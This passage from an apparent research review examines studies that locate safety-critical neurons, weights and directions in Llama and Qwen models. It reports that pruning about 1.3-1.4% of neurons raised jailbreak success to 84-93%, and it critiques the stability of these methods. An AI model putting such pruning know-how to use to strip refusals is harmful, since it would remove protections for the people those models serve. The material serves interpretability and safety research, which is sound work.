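The score is the squared length of this change, averaged over the examples. It estimates how much the module's output would change if the neuron always produced its average value. When An and colleagues pruned a neuron, they added its average contribution back as a constant, so they could remove a neuron that always produced the same value without changing the module's output.

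Their results suggest that the score is good at finding neurons a model can do without. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a sample of text. A perplexity of 12 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 12 equally likely tokens. Using the score to remove 20% of LLaMA-7B raised its perplexity from 12.62 to 14.62, compared with 22.12 for a rival method they had adapted from the pruning of single weights. When they removed half the model, perplexity rose to 31.80 with the score and 366.43 with the rival method.

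This success doesn't guarantee that the score can find safety-critical neurons. An and colleagues used the bottom of the ranking, where the dispensable neurons are, but Li and Kim also need the neurons that matter most for safety. The score measures only the change in a module's own output, not the effect on refusals. The score that Wei and colleagues preferred connects a weight to the refusal more directly. It estimates how much the probability of the recorded response would change if the weight became zero, though this is still an approximation.

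Deleting a neuron also differs from replacing it with its average. A neuron whose activation is always 10 scores zero, but deleting it removes a large constant from the module's output. The score is a reliable guide to the effect of deletion only if the neuron's average contribution is small or something compensates for its loss.

### Putting layers on one scale

Raw scores vary greatly between layers, and between attention and feed-forward modules. If researchers ranked all the neurons together by raw score, nearly all those selected might come from a few layers where scores happen to be large. To prevent this, An and colleagues subtract the layer's average score from each neuron's score and divide the result by the layer's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its scores spread. Li and Kim standardise their scores in the same way.

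If three neurons in one layer have scores of 1, 2 and 3, and three in another have 100, 200 and 300, standardising within each layer turns both sets into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The highest-scoring neurons in the two layers then rank equally, because they stand out equally from the other neurons in their layers.

Standardising makes safety scores and utility scores each average zero within every layer, so the difference between them also averages zero. Unless the two scores are identical for every neuron in a layer, some neurons must score higher for safety than for utility, even if the layer has nothing to do with refusals. A high difference means only that a neuron stands out more on the safety set than on the utility set.

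### Sorting neurons into four groups

Li and Kim expected to find four kinds of neuron. Safety-critical neurons matter for refusals but hardly affect utility, and utility-critical neurons matter mainly for utility. Complex neurons matter for both, and redundant neurons matter little for either. They call the first two groups "exclusive", but qualify this with "relatively" on their project page.

Li and Kim first sort neurons by the sum of the two scores. Neurons with the lowest sums vary little on either set, so they are candidates for the redundant group. The next step is to subtract the utility score from the safety score. Neurons with the highest differences are classed as safety-critical, those with the lowest as utility-critical, and the rest as complex. The main text of the paper reverses the highest and lowest differences, but this appears to be a slip. The appendix uses the order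 given here, which is the only one that fits the paper's definitions.

An example with four neurons shows how the arithmetic produces the four groups. Each neuron has outgoing weights whose squares add up to 0.5, and each is measured on three safety examples and three utility examples. Activations of 0, 2 and 4 have an average of 2 and a variance of (4 + 0 + 4) / 2 = 4, so the score is 4 × 0.5 = 2. Activations of 1, 1 and 1 have a variance of 0, so the score is 0.

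| Activations on safety set | Activations on utility set | Safety score | Utility score | Sum | Difference | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Safety-critical |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | Utility-critical |
| 0, 2, 4 | 0, 2, 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | Complex |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Redundant |

The example skips standardising, and its scores are either 0 or 2, so the groups separate cleanly. Real scores can fall anywhere in between, so a neuron with a safety score of 2 and a utility score of 1 could be classed as safety-critical or complex, depending on the threshold the researchers choose.

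Ranking by the difference can also favour neurons that matter a lot for utility. A neuron with scores of 10 for safety and 7 for utility has a difference of 3, so it ranks above the first neuron in the table, which has no utility score. Wei and colleagues guarded against this by starting with the weights that scored highest for safety and discarding any that also scored highly for utility.

They also found that some correction for utility is essential. When they removed the weights that scored highest for safety without considering utility, Llama-2-7B-Chat stopped refusing altogether, but its average accuracy on six tests fell from 58% to about 35%. Three of those tests offer two answers and the other three normally offer four, so random guessing would score about 37.5%. The weights that mattered most for refusals were largely the ones that mattered for producing any sensible text.

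The score measures variation within each set and ignores differences between the sets. Suppose a neuron detected harmful requests perfectly, with an activation of 5 on every safety example and 0 on every utility example. Its variance would be zero on both sets, so the method would class it as redundant. Real neurons are noisier, and a neuron that is much more active on one set will usually vary more on it too. Pruning the redundant group can check for this problem, because refusals should drop sharply if the group contains many neurons that detect harm.

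### The size of each group

The scores put neurons in order but don't determine how many belong in each group. To decide that, Li and Kim pruned different shares of the neurons from the relevant end of each ranking, measured safety and utility each time, and chose the share that seemed to separate the two best. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, they arrived at these figures:

| Group | Share of neurons |
|---|---|
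| Safety-critical | 1.3% |
| Utility-critical | 13.3% |
| Redundant | 14.8% |
| Complex | 70.6% |

Llama-2-7B has 4,096 attention channels and 11,008 feed-forward channels in each of its 32 layers, or about 483,000 in total. If each channel counts as one neuron, about 6,300 of them, or 1.3%, are safety-critical. This percentage doesn't show how those neurons work together.

The largest group, the complex neurons, makes up 70.6% of the total and is the least certain, because it contains every neuron that did not qualify for another group. Li and Kim interpret these neurons as supplying general knowledge that both safety and utility need, which is plausible because a model must understand a request before it can answer or refuse it. But their main pruning results cover only the other three groups, so they have not shown that all the complex neurons contribute to both. Some may be weakly redundant,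 or may matter for abilities that neither set of examples tests.

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the safety-critical share was almost the same, at 1.4%, but the utility-critical and redundant shares were about half as large, at 6.8% and 6.6%. That leaves about 85% of the neurons in the complex group. The smaller redundant share might mean that Llama-3 uses more of its neurons, since Meta trained it on far more text than Llama-2. It might also result from where Li and Kim chose to stop pruning.

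### What happened when they pruned each group

Li and Kim ran the 100 reserved AdvBench prompts with and without a system prompt, and judged the answers by keywords. They measured utility by average accuracy on the six tests that Wei and colleagues used, and by perplexity on Wikipedia text. The last two columns of the table give the attack success rate.

| Neurons pruned | Average accuracy | Perplexity | Attacks, with system prompt | Attacks, without |
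|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B-Chat** | | | | |
| None | 58.3% | 6.49 | 3% | 18% |
| Safety-critical (1.3%) | 56.9% | 6.76 | 19% | 84% |
| Utility-critical (13.3%) | 42.7% | 180.2 | 23% | 48% |
| Redundant (14.8%) | 55.5% | 8.32 | 6% | 19% |
| **Llama-3-8B-Instruct** | | | | |
| None | 61.2% | 7.74 | 2% | 29% |
| Safety-critical (1.4%) | 57.6% | 9.06 | 80% | 93% |
| Utility-critical (6.8%) | 44.4% | 269.2 | 16% | 24% |
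| Redundant (6.6%) | 60.8% | 8.52 | 1% | 24% |

Pruning safety-critical neurons, 1.4% of Llama-3's total, raised the average attack success rate from 15.5% to 86.5% and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Pruning almost five times as many utility-critical neurons lowered accuracy by 16.8 points but left most refusals in place. Each operation mainly harmed what the scores had predicted. General damage alone doesn't explain the lost refusals, since the second operation should then have harmed safety much more than the first.

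Removing redundant neurons had little effect on attack success, roughly as predicted. In Llama-2, removing 14.8% of all neurons raised attack success by three points with a system prompt and one point without. In Llama-3, removing 6.6% slightly lowered it. The redundant group therefore can't contain many harm detectors that refusals depend on, unless other neurons can replace them.

### The missing numbers for Llama-2

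The average attack success rates that Li and Kim report match the averages of the two columns above for Llama-3, but not for Llama-2. For Llama-2, they report an average of 66% after pruning the safety-critical neurons, but the two values in the columns, 19% and 84%, average 51.5%. Their other Llama-2 averages are 10% for the unpruned model (the columns average 10.5%), 28.3% after pruning utility-critical neurons (35.5%) and 14.6% after pruning redundant neurons (12.5%).

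One possible explanation is that the table leaves out a third test. Wei and colleagues used three. The first was normal use with a system prompt. The other two omitted the system prompt. One of these added an optimised string of characters to the request, and the other sampled five answers and counted the attack as successful if any of them complied. If Llama-2's results on a third test were 9%, 95%, 14% and 19%, in the order of the table, all four of Li and Kim's averages would be right apart from a small rounding error, but this is only a guess. The two columns in the table support a rise of 41 points for Llama-2, while Li and Kim report 56.

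Although the average does not show it, Llama-2 with a system prompt still refused 81% of the harmful requests after losing its safety-critical neurons. Pruning the utility-critical neurons had a slightly larger effect, though a difference of four prompts in 100 could easily be chance. Meta's standard system prompt for Llama-2 tells the model to avoid harmful content. If Li and Kim used it, the pruned model could still refuse when told to, and had mainly lost its tendency to refuse without being told. In Llama-3, pruning the safety-critical neurons raised attack success to 80% even with a system prompt, so the two models depended on these neurons differently.

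### The cost to ordinary ability

By definition, removing a safety-critical neuron should hardly affect utility. Llama-2 meets this requirement fairly well, losing 1.3 points. All the accuracies in Li and Kim's table are multiples of half a point, which suggests that each test had 200 questions. With so few questions, a loss of this size could be noise.

Pruning Llama-3's safety-critical neurons lowered its accuracy by 4 to 6 points on five of the six tests and raised it by 2 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Guessing would score about 37.5% on average, so the unpruned model was only 23.7 points better than chance, and it lost about 15% of that margin after pruning. Pruning 6.6% of the neurons from the redundant group lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, so the safety-critical neurons clearly also contributed to ordinary tasks.

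Neuron for neuron, the safety-critical group may even contribute as much to Llama-3's general abilities as the utility-critical group. Accuracy fell by about 2.6 points for every 1% of the model's neurons removed from the safety-critical group, and by about 2.5 points for the utility-critical group. This comparison understates the contribution of the utility-critical neurons, because accuracy can't fall much further once a model is close to guessing, while perplexity rose enormously. A fairer test would prune 1.4% of the neurons from each group and compare the damage. Without that test, the evidence that safety-critical neurons matter for refusals is stronger than the evidence that they matter for little else.

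### When a broken model counts as unsafe

Pruning the utility-critical neurons raised Llama-2's attack success rate from 18% to 48% without a system prompt. However, the model's perplexity rose from 6.49 to 180, so it had probably lost much of its ability to write coherent text, and keyword judging counts nonsense as a successful attack. The result is therefore weak evidence that these neurons, which were selected for having little to do with safety, were responsible for many of the model's refusals.

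Wei and colleagues used the same kind of judge and observed that removing weights important to utility can leave a model unable to write grammatical sentences, which undermines its refusals. Even random pruning made their model noticeably less safe by this measure, and its accuracy fell below 50% after they removed just 10% of the weights. One would therefore expect any serious damage to a model to raise attack success somewhat.

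This objection is much weaker against the main result. After losing its safety-critical neurons, Llama-2 had a perplexity of 6.76 and nearly its original accuracy, so it could presumably still write clear answers. Many of the successful attacks therefore probably produced real compliance, though keywords can't show whether the answers were harmful or useful. A judge such as Llama Guard, which Li and Kim used in their fine-tuning experiments, would have given better evidence.

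By contrast, Llama-3 without its utility-critical neurons still produced refusal phrases for 76% of the harmful requests when given no system prompt, slightly more than the intact model, although its perplexity was 269 and its accuracy was not far above guessing. The neurons that support refusals may have kept working while other abilities failed, as Li and Kim's account predicts, or the damaged model may have repeated stock phrases whatever the input. Testing it on harmless requests would help to decide between these explanations, because a model that still refused selectively should not refuse those.

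The baseline success rates are also uncertain. Three of the 100 test prompts succeeded against the unpruned Llama-2 with a system prompt. In Li and Kim's fine-tuning experiments, which seem to use the full list, one prompt in 520 succeeded against the same model. The settings must have differed somehow, perhaps in prompt format or sampling method. This matters little for a jump to 84% or 93%, but it makes changes of a few percentage points hard to interpret.

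### How far the result extends

Keeping 100 prompts apart from the other 420 was sensible, because it prevents the method from succeeding just by selecting neurons that respond to particular test prompts. But both sets come from AdvBench and consist of blunt instructions to do something harmful. The neurons Li and Kim found may matter less when a request hides its purpose or comes in the middle of a long conversation. Testing on HEx-PHI, which they used elsewhere in the paper, would have shown whether the pruning results hold for prompts from another source.

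Another weakness is that Li and Kim chose the group sizes by looking at how much safety and utility were lost after pruning. If they used the same 100 prompts and six tests for this as for the final results, the table shows the most favourable of several divisions. This could make safety and utility look a little more separable than they would on fresh tests, but it could not plausibly explain the whole rise in Llama-3's attack success rate.

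The two Llama models date from 2023 and 2024, have only about seven and eight billion weights, and are similar in design. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that the findings hold for much larger models, or for models that reason at length before answering or refusing.

The pruning results also don't establish that a small share of neurons is enough to determine whether the model answers or refuses. Pruning tests only whether the model can keep refusing without those neurons. Removing a fuse silences a radio, even though the fuse doesn't receive the signal or play the music. Similarly, the 1.3% may be one necessary link in a process that also depends on many of the complex neurons, which are needed to interpret the user's request.

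Li and Kim acknowledge that they have "partially validated" their hypothesis, and that safety relies on these neurons but is "not constructed by" them. To show that a small set of neurons is sufficient for safety, researchers would have to make an unsafe model safe by changing only those neurons, then check that it refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones.

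## Whether safety sits in a distinct and stable set of components

Li and Kim's pruning experiments give good evidence that two Llama models need certain neurons to refuse. It is a stronger claim that this set of neurons is unique, meaning that a new search with different examples would find the same ones, or that it is sufficient, meaning that these neurons could make an unsafe model refuse. Results from other teams that looked for safety in other places cast doubt on uniqueness and give limited support to sufficiency.

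### Where other teams found safety

In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Zongmin Li and colleagues (2026) tested four methods of locating safety that search for units of very different sizes.

Wei and colleagues used two scores to look for individual safety-critical weights. SNIP is based on the probability of the recorded refusal, while Wanda estimates how much the output of the weight's own module would change if the weight were removed. They defined the safety region as the highest-scoring few percent of the weights in each matrix. They found that freezing this region did not stop later fine-tuning from damaging safety.

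A method called SafeNeuron defines a neuron as one row or column of a single weight matrix, which is about half of what Li and Kim mean by the word. It estimates how much removing each neuron would change the model's internal activity on a harmful request, and keeps only the neurons that rank near the top for every harmful request in a set. According to Li and colleagues' account of the SafeNeuron work, removing these neurons made models much less safe, and training only these neurons on safety examples made models safer without harming their general abilities.

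SafeLayer selects a block of neighbouring layers in the middle of the model, where hidden states for harmful and ordinary requests begin to diverge. NLSR works on LoRA weights, small extra matrices that developers train instead of a model's original weights to save computation. It trains a set of these weights for safety and keeps the 20% with the largest values.

Each of these searches can find something that refusals depend on while missing other things they also depend on. Li and colleagues also mention a study in which disabling one attention head, a small part of an attention module, made harmful answers 16 times as frequent. Like Li and Kim's neurons, that head may be only one of several components that refusals need.

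### How to measure whether two searches agree

Li and colleagues propose three requirements for a safety region. The first two are that changing the region should change how the model responds to harmful requests and should not affect its other abilities. Most earlier studies checked these two to some extent. The third, which Li and colleagues call convergent identifiability, is that different sets of harmful requests should identify the same region. If the region belongs to the model, it should not depend much on which requests researchers use to find it.

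They measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of components that every search selected, divided by the number that at least one search selected:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(S_1,\dots,S_n)=\frac{|S_1\cap\dots\cap S_n|}{|S_1\cup\dots\cup S_n|}$$

Suppose that a search with one set of harmful requests selects neurons 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a search with another set selects neurons 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8. The two searches share four neurons out of eight, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.5. If a search with ordinary requests selects neurons 1, 2 and 3, removing those leaves 4, 5 and 6 from the first search and 4, 7 and 8 from the second. These share one neuron out of five. The IoU falls to 0.2 because most of the original overlap came from neurons that the model also uses for ordinary requests.

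The measure gets stricter as the number of searches grows. If a third set of harmful requests yields neurons 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the IoU is 3/9, or 0.33, before the utility neurons are removed. After they are removed, it is 0, although each pair of regions still shares a neuron.

### Ten datasets, and how little the regions shared

Li and colleagues ran each method on three or four open models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each method that selects weights or neurons, they used ten sets of harmful requests, one from the method's original paper and nine drawn from PKU-SafeRLHF, a large public collection. Each set covered many kinds of harm and was as large as the original, which ranged from 128 examples for the single-weight scores to 2,000 for NLSR. To find the utility region, they ran the same method on Wei and colleagues' filtered set of ordinary instructions from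 Alpaca.

The ranges in this table cover different models and, for SNIP and Wanda, different cut-offs.

| Method | What it selects | IoU of ten safety regions | IoU after removing the utility region |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | LoRA weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |
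| SafeLayer | Layers | No region found | No region found |

The scores for neurons mean that about half of the neurons selected with at least one dataset were selected with all of them. After the utility neurons were removed, the share fell to about one in six.

These numbers are low for something that should be a fixed property of the model, but they are far above chance. Two random selections of 1% of a model's weights would have an IoU of about 0.005, and ten would almost certainly share no weights. The ten sets of top 1% weights that SNIP selected in Llama-2-7B-Chat had an IoU of 0.29, and still had 0.18 after the top 2% for utility were removed. There seems to be a stable core, but the selection of many other components depends on the choice of examples.

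The drop after removing utility neurons is especially large for SafeNeuron, from 0.62 to 0.16 in Llama-2-7B-Chat. One reason may be its loose cut-off, which keeps the top 1,000 neurons in an attention matrix for each request, about a quarter of the 4,096 in this model. Neurons that are important for almost any text will make this cut-off on every harmful request, whichever dataset the researchers use. This would raise the score before removal for a reason unrelated to safety.

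NLSR's results are harder to interpret because it trains new LoRA weights for every dataset, and two training runs can reach similar behaviour through different weights. Some of its instability, including the score of 0.01 on Mistral-7B, may come from the training.

### Whether the type of harmful request matters

Nine of the ten datasets for SafeNeuron came from the same collection and were almost identical in their average meaning. Li and colleagues noticed that this similarity could hide disagreement. When they added the datasets one at a time, starting with the original set, the tenth lowered the overlap for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by only 3.3%, which made the regions appear to converge. When they reversed the order and added the original set last, the overlap fell by 23.7%, from about 0.25 to 0.19. The original set differed only slightly in meaning from the other nine, but this was enough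 to noticeably change which neurons were identified.

They then made datasets that each covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs, cybercrime or human trafficking. For SNIP and Wanda, datasets with more similar meanings led to more similar regions, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. But the five datasets gave only ten pairs to compare, and the correlations for SNIP on Llama-2-7B-Chat were weak enough to be due to chance. For SafeNeuron, they used twelve datasets and found correlations of only 0.12 to 0.28.

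Li and colleagues suggest that the weak correlation between neuron overlap and subject means SafeNeuron depends less on the subject of the requests and more on patterns inside the model. However, if SafeNeuron reliably found the model's own safety neurons, the correlation would be weak because the overlap would be high for every pair of datasets. Its overlap across ten mixed datasets was low, so some of the variation may be noise in the selection.

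### The layer method

SafeLayer has two stages, and only the first held up. In that stage, researchers measure how similar a model's hidden states are for two ordinary requests, and for an ordinary request and a harmful one. In the earliest layers, both kinds of pair are about equally similar. The gap between them begins to widen in the middle layers and then levels off. Li and colleagues found this pattern in all four models they tested, with all ten sets of harmful requests.

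The second stage finds the exact block of layers. Researchers multiply the weights in a candidate block by a constant and count how often the model refuses harmless but alarming-sounding questions, such as how to kill a Python process. They extend the block one layer at a time. In models where the constant is above 1, refusals should rise while the added layers belong to the safety region and fall afterwards, so the peak marks the end of the region.

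The code for counting refusals was not available, so Li and colleagues tried keyword matching and a GPT-4 judge, which agreed closely with a human reader on 100 answers from each model. Neither method reproduced the reported number of refusals for unmodified Llama-2. When they repeated the procedure with three sets of harmless questions, Llama-2 had peaks at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, and Llama-3 at layers 13, 16 and 28. For Phi-3, where the constant is below 1 and researchers look for a minimum, two of the three sets produced no minimum.

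Models seem to start distinguishing harmful requests from ordinary ones at a consistent depth. This doesn't mean that a separate block of layers is responsible for refusing, and an attempt to find where such a block begins and ends failed.

### What the test implies for Li and Kim's neurons

Li and colleagues did not test or cite the NC State method, but the comparison is still relevant because Li and Kim also correct for utility, by subtracting one score from the other. Li and Kim's safety-critical neurons are most like the regions in the last column of the table above, where agreement was worst. Their search used only AdvBench, so it could not have shown whether other requests would have identified different neurons.

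On the other hand, the details of the method could matter a lot. Wanda's selections were about twice as stable as SNIP's on the same models, although the two differ only in how they score a weight. Li and Kim's score measures variation in a neuron's activity, which SafeNeuron doesn't use, and they choose 1.3% of the neurons from a single ranking, so their selection could be more or less stable than SafeNeuron's. Someone could settle this with little compute by running Li and Kim's search on Llama-2-7B-Chat with ten sets of harmful requests and comparing the ten lists of about 6,300 neurons each.

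Two methods can score low on overlap even if both find neurons that safety depends on. If 30 neurons all carry the same signal, and the model stops refusing when it loses any ten of them, two searches could select completely different sets of ten. Their IoU would be zero, but both would be right that removing their set breaks safety. Li and colleagues leave the relation between overlap and actual safety to future work. They describe their results as a diagnosis of how consistent the methods are, and say the results do not negate the methods' demonstrated effectiveness in particular settings.

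They also note that they used mostly English data, a few models of moderate size and a narrow measure of agreement, and that they studied only weights, not the activations those weights produce. They are therefore cautious about whether a safety region exists. There may be none, because the parts that matter for safety are spread out and change with the input. There may be a rough region without a sharp boundary. Or a model may use other neurons for the same purpose when someone freezes or removes one set.

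### Directions in place of neurons

Some researchers look for safety in a direction in a model's hidden states, to which every neuron in a layer can contribute a little. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 work by Andy Arditi and others that isolated one such direction. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The paper also cites later evidence that several directions control refusals.

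Their own experiments mostly concern directions of change in the weights. Aligning a model changes each of its weight matrices, and each change is itself a matrix. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into directions, ordered by how much of the change each accounts for. The top directions form a subspace. If this subspace affected only safety, developers could protect a model's safety by preventing later training from changing the weights in those directions.

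To test this, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models and kept only the part of the new change, Δ, that lay within the alignment subspace. This is called a projection:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{aligned}} + P_k\,\Delta, \qquad P_k = U_k U_k^{\top}$$

The columns of U are the top k directions. For example, if the change is (3, 4) and the subspace is the first axis, the projection is (3, 0), which keeps 9/25 of the energy (the sum of the squares).

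One study used five models: Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-2 7B and three sizes of Qwen-2.5. It trained one copy of each on 20,000 mathematics problems and another on 4,000 unsafe answers, then measured accuracy on GSM8K and used GPT-4o-mini to grade the harmfulness of answers to AdvBench from 1 to 5. As a control, it repeated the projection with random directions. In every case, half the directions kept about half the energy of the change, so the top directions did not capture more of the harmful change than of the useful one.

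The top directions did affect behaviour more than random ones. The table gives results for the aligned model, the model with half of the new change (in either random or top directions), and the model with all of it.

| Model | Mathematics accuracy: aligned / random half / top half / all | Harm score: aligned / random half / top half / all |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 20% / 25% / 26% / 30% | 1.74 / 2.15 / 2.61 / 3.41 |
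| Llama-3.2 1B | 13% / 22% / 25% / 36% | 2.80 / 3.34 / 3.51 / 4.07 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47% / 53% / 55% / 61% | 1.55 / 1.74 / 1.92 / 2.09 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61% / 64% / 65% / 72% | 1.47 / 1.66 / 1.81 / 2.16 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74% / 75% / 76% / 81% | 1.30 / 1.48 / 1.66 / 2.12 |

Changes in the top directions made models better at mathematics after mathematics training and more harmful after harmful training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in these directions has a large effect, whatever its purpose.

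In Llama-2, the alignment directions seem to have a much bigger advantage over random directions for harmful training than for useful training, although the paper describes the two effects as equal. The top half of the alignment directions produced 52% of the full increase in harm, compared with 25% for random directions. For mathematics, the figures were 60% and 50%. Three of the other models show the same tendency, but the accuracies are too coarse to measure its size. The directions certainly aren't exclusive to safety, but they may be more important for safety than for mathematics.

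In another experiment, they trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the resulting change that lay in the alignment subspace. Harmfulness and accuracy fell together, whereas harmfulness would have fallen faster if the subspace had directions specific to harm. Removing the top directions also lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, for a similar reduction in harm.

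Ponkshe and colleagues also measured how far the main directions of the changes from different kinds of training overlapped, to look for a safety subspace they might have missed. The strongest overlap was never between alignment and harmful training, in any layer of any model, even though these push safety in opposite ways and so would be expected to share directions. In the main comparisons, it was between harmful training and mathematics training. A shared training setup may explain this. The researchers ran both of those trainings themselves, starting from the same aligned model with the same settings, whereas the alignment was done by Meta or Qwen's developers, who trained on far more data for many purposes.

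### Two weak points in the case against a safety subspace

An official aligned model differs from its pretrained version in much more than safety, so it is unsurprising that the directions of that change serve general learning. To address this, Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the tests with models that they had trained only on safe answers from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. But this training made the models only slightly safer. Llama-2 7B's harm score fell from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's aligned version scored 1.74. Because the training added so little safety, the repeated tests are weak evidence about where safety is located. Ponkshe and colleagues report that their findings also hold for a model they trained with direct preference optimisation, another common method.

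The evidence from the models' activity is also weak. The researchers recorded hidden states for 5,000 mathematics prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful collections. The two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the mathematics prompts, which the researchers took as evidence that models have no separate region for harmful content.

However, two groups can occupy the same subspace and still be easy to tell apart. If every harmful prompt had a value of 1 along some direction and every harmless prompt had a value of −1, both groups would lie on the same line. Their subspaces would overlap completely, but the sign would still separate them perfectly. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Arditi's refusal direction, or with the harmfulness signal that other researchers have found at the end of a request.

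This result also does not rule out a small set of safety-critical neurons. The positions of those neurons would form their own subspace, and Ponkshe and colleagues did not test subspaces of that kind. Their evidence is strongest against defences that try to filter harm out of a fine-tuned model by removing whole directions. It is also consistent with the overlap study's finding that much of what models use for safety has other uses too.

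### Is the neuron the right unit?

Li and Kim conclude that the neuron is the basic unit of safety in a language model, which is a stronger claim than that some neurons matter for refusals. For several years, most interpretability researchers would have doubted this, because a single neuron often responds to unrelated subjects. Many of them turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that split a model's activity into features that are easier to understand.

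Recent work has renewed the case for using neurons to analyze language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that they could describe a model's computation with as few active feed-forward neurons as sparse autoencoder features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time a Qwen model processed text, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have one main function, and that another model, given a short description of a neuron, could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy.

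The study that bears most directly on safety is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), by Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of the Anthropic Fellows Program. They argue that researchers should look at what a neuron adds to the model's activity as well as what makes it respond. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to seemingly unrelated text about the Gospels, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to produce the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

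In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons for practical safety tasks in open models. They chose the neurons by reading descriptions and examples, without any training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

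Steering with a neuron means adding the neuron's outgoing weights to the model's hidden states. This is the same operation that researchers use with a refusal direction, so the two accounts of safety are closer than they look. If r is the refusal direction, and neuron j has activation a and outgoing weights w, the push that a feed-forward module gives towards refusal is

$$r\cdot\sum_j a_j w_j=\sum_j a_j\,(w_j\cdot r)$$

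Each term in the sum on the right is one neuron's contribution. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) uses this idea to find safety neurons by measuring how strongly each neuron's output points along the refusal direction. One neuron that contributes 1 adds less to the sum than 200 neurons that contribute 0.01 each. The formula holds whether refusals depend on a few neurons or on thousands of small contributions, so it can't show which is true. Single neurons perform worse as detectors, which suggests that information about harm is at least partly spread across neurons.

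*From Detection to Refusal* also gives a reason to doubt that feed-forward neurons alone could account for safety. These neurons process each token separately, but the model has to combine several words to tell a request for help with killing a process from one for help with killing a person. The attention modules do this, and the neurons can then only strengthen or transform the resulting signal. Li and Kim partly address this objection by including channels in the attention modules among their units, but their basic unit then covers two kinds of component with different functions.

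These studies make it reasonable to analyse safety neuron by neuron, but they don't show that the neuron is more basic than the other units. Shone and Dunlap reach a similar position on facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons mostly represented related concepts. Refusals could work the same way, with each neuron's role easy to understand but no small group of neurons responsible for the whole refusal.

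### Whether a set can be unique or sufficient

Compensation between neurons makes it harder to find a complete set. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) studied models that process both images and text. When researchers silence one safety neuron, others working in parallel can take over its function, a process known as self-repair, so the silenced neuron may seem unimportant. According to the paper, a single search therefore systematically undercounts the neurons that matter. If the same is true of the Llama models, Li and Kim's 1.3% would be an underestimate, and another search could find more neurons.

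The evidence is better on whether a small set of neurons can be sufficient for safety. Li and Kim's pruning experiments tested only the effect of removing neurons, but in *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), researchers selected about 5% of a model's neurons and replaced their activations with those from a safety-aligned version of the model, a technique called activation patching. This restored over 90% of the aligned model's safety on several tests and did not affect general ability.

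The aligned model had already processed the request with all of its neurons, so the values that the researchers copied may have contained information about how it would respond. The experiment shows that 5% of the neurons can carry enough information to make another model behave safely. It doesn't show whether those neurons could detect a harmful request without the others.

Training gives a different kind of evidence, because it changes the model permanently and needs no second model to supply the answers. In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the feed-forward neurons whose activity best distinguished harmful requests from ordinary ones. They grouped neurons that responded similarly and trained one shared adjustment for each group, keeping the rest of the model frozen. Across the text models they tested, training only about 400,000 parameters lowered the average success rate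 of jailbreaks from 44.5% to 1.1%.

They also found some evidence of stability. After finding the neurons in a base model, they used the same neurons and groups, without searching again, to repair ten further fine-tuned versions of it. The average attack success rate fell from 53.8% to 0.8%, so the neurons were evidently still useful for controlling refusals after the model had changed. This result is compatible with that of Li and colleagues, who tested stability across sets of harmful requests rather than across versions of a model.

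Changing a small set of neurons was enough to make a model much safer. But this doesn't prove that the model's safety was already located in those neurons, since training can often achieve its objective with whatever weights it is allowed to change. The result would be evidence about location if the same training worked much worse on an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

The patching study also suggests that neurons can be sufficient for safety without being exclusive to it. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* reports that the most important neurons for safety and helpfulness overlap significantly, but that the two require different patterns of activity in those neurons. It attributes the alignment tax to this difference, since training that moves the shared neurons towards the pattern for safety moves them away from the one for helpfulness. A developer therefore can't avoid the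 conflict just by sorting the neurons into two groups.

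## Freezing safety-critical neurons during fine-tuning

Li and Kim argue that harmless fine-tuning damages refusals because a model learns a new task partly by repurposing neurons that used to support them. If they are right, freezing those neurons should let a developer teach the model the task without losing the refusals. Freezing could also work for some other reason, so the explanation and the method need separate evidence.

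### How neurons changed roles

To test the explanation, Li and Kim fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, rescored all the neurons and sorted them into the same four groups. Each row of the table shows where the neurons from one group ended up, as percentages of all the model's neurons.

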